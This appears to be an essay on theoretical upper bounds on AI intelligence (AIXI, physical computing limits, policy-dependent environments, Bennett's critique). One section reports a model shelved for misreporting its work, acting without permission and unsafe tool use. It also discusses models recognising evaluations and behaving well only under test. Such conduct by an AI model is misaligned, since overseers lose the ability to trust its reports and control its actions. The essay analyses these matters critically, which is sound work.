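Theorists designed the games in which AIXI loses as tests of definitions, and few people will ever meet anything like Omega. The games are relevant to the capability ceilings of real AI systems only if real rewards often depend on more than a system's output, and if those systems don't reach some other limit first.

### Where only the output counts

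In much of what people want from AI in science and engineering, the reward depends only on the agent's output. A proof checker gives the same verdict whether a student, a neural network or AIXI wrote the proof. A laboratory test of how tightly a molecule binds to a protein gives the same result whoever designed the molecule. Tasks like these are ordinary environments, so AIXI's bound covers them, and the Omega and Death in Damascus cases don't change how much reward an agent can get in them.

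Any agent that people can build will also be far below AIXI on average, and a shortage of computation will limit it long before AIXI's bound does. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that some tasks have a best policy that runs within one time limit, while every policy within a tighter limit does arbitrarily worse. A policy within the tighter limit can match the best one on all its training tasks and then do arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer ones. Rewards in these tasks don't depend on the agent's code or on predictions of its choices, so more computation helps only by allowing better actions.

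Data is a limit too. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden function maps each number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. A learner sees that the function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess its value at 0. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and each possible value at 0 occurs in exactly one in 19 of them. A learner that treats all functions as equally likely therefore learns nothing about the value at 0 from the three observations, while one that favours short programs will probably guess that every number maps to itself.

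AIXI works from the same observations as any other agent, so its bound already accounts for limited data. But AIXI weighs every program that fits the data, which no real learner can do. A real learner may therefore need many more observations to reach the same prediction.

### Physical limits on computation

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out what physics allows a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, whatever its design. He starts from a result in quantum mechanics. A system with average energy $E$ needs a time of at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where $\hbar$ is about $1.05 \times 10^{-34}$ joule seconds. Flipping a bit is such a move, so

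$$\text{operations per second} \;\le\; \frac{2E}{\pi\hbar} .$$

A kilogram of matter has an energy of $mc^2$, or about $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, which allows about $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then runs more slowly. The number of distinct states the matter can be in limits the memory to about $10^{31}$ bits.

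Lloyd stresses that engineers may never reach these limits. Nearly all the energy in an ordinary laptop is in the form of its particles' mass, and the laptop uses billions of electrons to store a single bit. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each chip performs $10^{15}$ operations per second, together they perform $10^{20}$. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would be about $5 \times 10^{30}$ times as fast.

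Even that computer could run only a tiny AIXItl, which takes about $2^l \cdot t$ steps per cycle. With $t = 1{,}000$, the computer could finish a cycle in one second if $l$ were at most 158 bits, or about 20 characters of text. Allowing it a year per cycle would raise that limit by only 25 bits.

Heat sets another limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit at temperature $T$ releases at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of energy as heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so one watt allows at most $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ erasures per second. If AIXItl runs with $l = 100$ and $t = 1{,}000$ and erases one bit per step, each cycle takes at least one gigawatt-hour, which is what a large power station produces in an hour. As Lloyd explains, reversible steps need not release any heat in principle, so Landauer's limit applies to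 erasing information, not to all computation.

The physical limits are therefore far above today's machines and far below what AIXI would need. On a task where only the output counts, a real system is limited by its hardware's speed, memory and energy, so the exact height of AIXI's bound makes no practical difference.

### Drivers who know the car

Many tasks involve other people, firms and AI systems, which try to find out what an agent is like before dealing with it. An agent may then earn more by being predictable, easy to check or affordable than by choosing cleverer actions.

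Bell and colleagues motivate their theory with self-driving cars whose caution other drivers exploit, and they cite reports of human drivers bullying timid cars on real roads. Here is a simple model of the problem. A car drives carefully on a share $p$ of days and aggressively on the rest. Other drivers don't know which style it is using today, but they know $p$, and they cut in more often if the car is usually careful. Say this costs the car $4p^2$ per day. A careful day then earns $10 - 4p^2$ and an aggressive day $6 - 4p^2$, so the average is

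$$p\,(10 - 4p^2) + (1-p)(6 - 4p^2) = 6 + 4p - 4p^2 .$$

Careful driving earns 4 more on any given day, so a car that learns by comparing days ends up always driving carefully. It then earns 6, while a car that mixes the two styles equally earns 7.

Whether this fits the definition of a policy-dependent environment depends on how the drivers know $p$. If they learned it by watching this car, they are responding to its past actions, so the environment is ordinary and AIXI's bound applies. The car could then deliberately build a reputation, and it wouldn't have to randomise, since alternating the two styles on a secret timetable would work as well.

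A new car of a familiar model is different because drivers can cut in on its first day, before it has done anything, if they have read about the model or met other cars of the same type. Its reward then depends on its policy and not on its own history. But if we treat the whole fleet as a single agent, the earlier cars' behaviour becomes part of that agent's history, and the environment is ordinary again. The manufacturer is in the position of that single agent, since it can choose a driving style for every car it sells.

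Bell and colleagues also think most real situations are only partly of this kind. Most of what a car deals with, such as a wet road, responds to the car's actions, not its policy. They also give the example of recommendation systems. A viewer may avoid a cat video because one click would fill the page with cats, so a recommendation's success depends partly on what viewers believe about the system.

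### A model that failed its tests

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at completing hard tasks without help, but did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

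In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" (giving up when a task becomes difficult). GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision to hold the model back part of the normal course of business, and that the company hoped to train later models from the same base.

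A model must now pass such tests at several points before it reaches its users. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with an alignment evaluation that could block even its own staff from using the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company says these requirements slow its releases.

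In this case, test results kept a more capable model off the market, but it is less clear which formal definition the case fits. If the model remembers its tests, the examiners are responding to actions in its history, so the environment is ordinary. An AIXI that gained from being released could then learn to behave well in front of examiners.

Examiners usually test one copy of a model and release others that have no memory of the test. What happens to the released copies depends on how the same policy acted in situations they may never face. This arrangement is close to an extended environment, except that examiners can try only a limited sample of situations.

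The reported reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra concerned only its behaviour, so they don't make the environment implementation-dependent. Inspecting a model's internals could make it so. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that outside evaluators will get access to saved versions of models, source code and training data. The environment would be implementation-dependent in the strict sense if evaluators approved one model and rejected another because of its internals, even though both gave the same outputs for every input.

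The definitions also require a reward, and it isn't obvious that being released is a reward for a language model. The clearest loser was OpenAI, which had paid to train a model it couldn't sell. The case therefore fits the definitions best if we score programs by what they earn for the company that chooses among them.

A more capable model might still pass a test by recognising it and behaving well only while it lasts. The new inspections are partly meant to guard against this. The research group Apollo will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect it. If such inspections become reliable, a system would need the right internals as well as good behaviour under test to be released.

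### Bennett's objection to disembodied software

Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) rejects AIXI's bound for a more general reason. He thinks AI theorists treat software and hardware as Descartes treated mind and body, as separate things that interact, and he calls this mistake computational dualism.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, puts the argument in symbols. Let $f_1$ be a program, $f_2$ the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and $f_3$ the environment, which decides whether the behaviour succeeds. The result is

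$$f_3(f_2(f_1)) ,$$

and a change to $f_2$ or $f_3$ can change it while the program stays the same. Suppose a program outputs 1 to turn left, and left is correct. On a robot with its wires crossed, the same program turns right and fails. Bennett concludes that claims about how intelligent the program is by itself are pointless. For AIXI he relies on Leike and Hutter's proof that a suitable universal machine makes almost any agent look optimal.

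This argument treats two kinds of interpreter alike. One is the physical hardware that carries out the agent's outputs. If it does nothing else, we can count it as part of the environment, and AIXI can learn about crossed wires as it can about anything else. The program in the example fails because it doesn't learn. (If the hardware also computes the agent, as Rob's registers do in the Precommitment game, it is harder to separate the agent from its environment.) The other interpreter is the universal machine that sets the weights of the hypotheses. Bennett's objection holds for this one, and Leike and Hutter themselves call AIXI a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine.

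Bennett's alternative describes the agent, its body and its surroundings as one system. A body can make only a finite set of distinctions, which he calls its vocabulary. A policy is a set of commitments expressed in that vocabulary, and its weakness is the number of ways to add further commitments without contradiction, counting the option of adding none. Bennett (2026), in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, renames this quantity "freedom", because people disliked the old name. For a program that may produce any of $a_c$ outputs in situation $c$, it is

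$$w = \prod_c \left(2^{a_c} - 1\right),$$

since the program could later restrict itself to any non-empty selection of those outputs. A program that permits three outputs in each of two situations has a freedom of 49. If it permits only one output in the second situation, its freedom is 7.

Bennett argues that an agent should choose, from the policies that fit what it has seen, the one that permits the widest range of behaviour rather than the one with the shortest description. Rewriting a program in another language changes its length but not the behaviour it permits. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, this rule generalised at a rate 110 to 500 percent higher than a preference for short descriptions. In the 2026 paper he used it to choose among trained neural networks, and it beat selection on held-out data in 29 of 30 comparisons.

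His upper bound on intelligence is what a system would achieve if it always found the policy with the most freedom and had the body with the most useful vocabulary. No practical system can expect to reach it, because finding that body means searching infinitely many possible bodies.

This bound is probably no more objective than AIXI's. Suppose one policy permits only red and another permits blue and green. In a vocabulary with these three colours, the first policy has a freedom of 1 and the second has a freedom of 3. In a vocabulary that distinguishes light red from dark red but not blue from green, these values are reversed. So the ranking depends on the vocabulary, much as Legg and Hutter's depends on the universal machine. Bennett can reply that an agent's body has a particular vocabulary, whereas nothing about an agent determines a universal machine. This is an advantage when we compare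 policies for the same body, but it doesn't tell us how to compare agents with different bodies.

Bennett's proof that the policy with the most freedom is the most likely to generalise also assumes that all broader tasks are equally likely. In the example with 19 numbers, treating all functions as equally likely made learning impossible. The example shows that equal probabilities are a substantial assumption about the world that needs a defence as much as a preference for simplicity does. It doesn't refute Bennett's theorem, because his assumption is about tasks rather than functions.

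Ebtekar and colleagues respond differently to the choice of machine. They accept that simplicity is relative, and measure it on a machine with access to all the information the learner already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but somebody who has memorised the play needs only its title to identify it. They prove that another predictor can beat universal prediction on such a machine only to the extent that the other predictor contains extra information about the data. The learner's situation then determines the machine, at least roughly. This helps with prediction, but an acting agent may still explore too little.

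### A higher ceiling

These cases can be read as showing that the true upper bound on intelligence is higher than AIXI. The best argument for this uses the actions AIXI would take after histories it can never reach, which affect rewards only in environments that simulate the agent. Another agent could copy AIXI everywhere except after those histories, where its actions are chosen to score as well as possible on a fixed, weighted list of environments that simulate agents. This agent would tie with AIXI in every ordinary environment and do at least as well on the list. It would do strictly better on the list unless AIXI's unreachable actions were already the best ones, and AIXI's formula doesn't choose those actions for their score on the list.

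The environments in this argument need an oracle to determine what AIXI would do, and the gain depends on their weights. If the only relevant environment has a weight of 0.01 and a maximum reward of 1, the new agent gains at most 0.01. A higher bound for ideal agents also doesn't give real systems more room to improve, because it doesn't change Lloyd's limits and no present system is close to either limit.

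### A weakness of one design

The cases can also be taken as evidence against only AIXI's design. In the Precommitment game, AIXItl gets the large reward as soon as it chooses Rob's program from outside. Developers of real systems already choose from outside when they train several versions of a model, test them and release the one they prefer, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. AIXI can't compare whole programs this way from inside a robot. A capable system could also choose a program from outside, by writing a short one that a wary partner can check and letting it handle the deal. Language models can already write programs for games in which the players read each other's code.

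This explains much of what AIXI loses, but other designs have the same weakness. The standard learning algorithms that Bell and colleagues studied settle on poor policies in Newcomb's problem for much the same reason a Cartesian agent would. Also, sending a delegate that the partner can check helps only if the partner doesn't care who sent it. A partner that wants to know whether the sender will keep to the deal next year has to examine the sender as well.

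### No single scale

*Universal Intelligence* aims to place every agent, natural or artificial, on one scale. These cases give a reason to doubt this is possible, because the order of two agents can reverse when we change the penalty on computation, the universal machine or what other players can observe. In an extreme example from Leike and Hutter, one universal machine puts nearly all the weight on an environment where the agent's first action determines whether it receives the maximum reward forever or nothing forever. Every policy then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, and the agent's later actions barely matter.

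Even on a natural machine, an agent's universal intelligence depends almost entirely on how it performs in simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, but that these contribute very little to the score. An agent that does well only at complex tasks, such as Deep Blue, therefore gets a low score.

Weak asymptotic optimality is a standard that doesn't depend on the machine. It requires an agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward to shrink to zero over time in every computable environment. An agent called BayesExp meets this standard, but AIXI doesn't. However, the standard compares an agent only with the best it could do from its current situation, so an agent can meet it by entering a trap where every action is equally bad. Leike and Hutter therefore doubt that it is a good definition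 of optimal behaviour.

Bennett's 2025 survey counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some more. This avoids having to weight the tasks, but it leaves most pairs of systems unranked, since each can usually do something the other can't. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) questions whether intelligence is a single property, and proposes measuring how generally a model performs across tasks. It shows that averaging over $n$ independent tasks cuts the estimate's error by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, so 100 tasks make it about ten times as precise as one, but adding tasks doesn't determine which ones should count.

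GPT-6.1 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing hard tasks alone, but worse at reporting honestly and staying within its permissions. Which model is better overall depends on how much each of these matters for the chooser's purposes. OpenAI gave enough weight to honesty and permissions to hold back the newer model, but a user who ran it on an isolated computer and checked every result might have preferred it.
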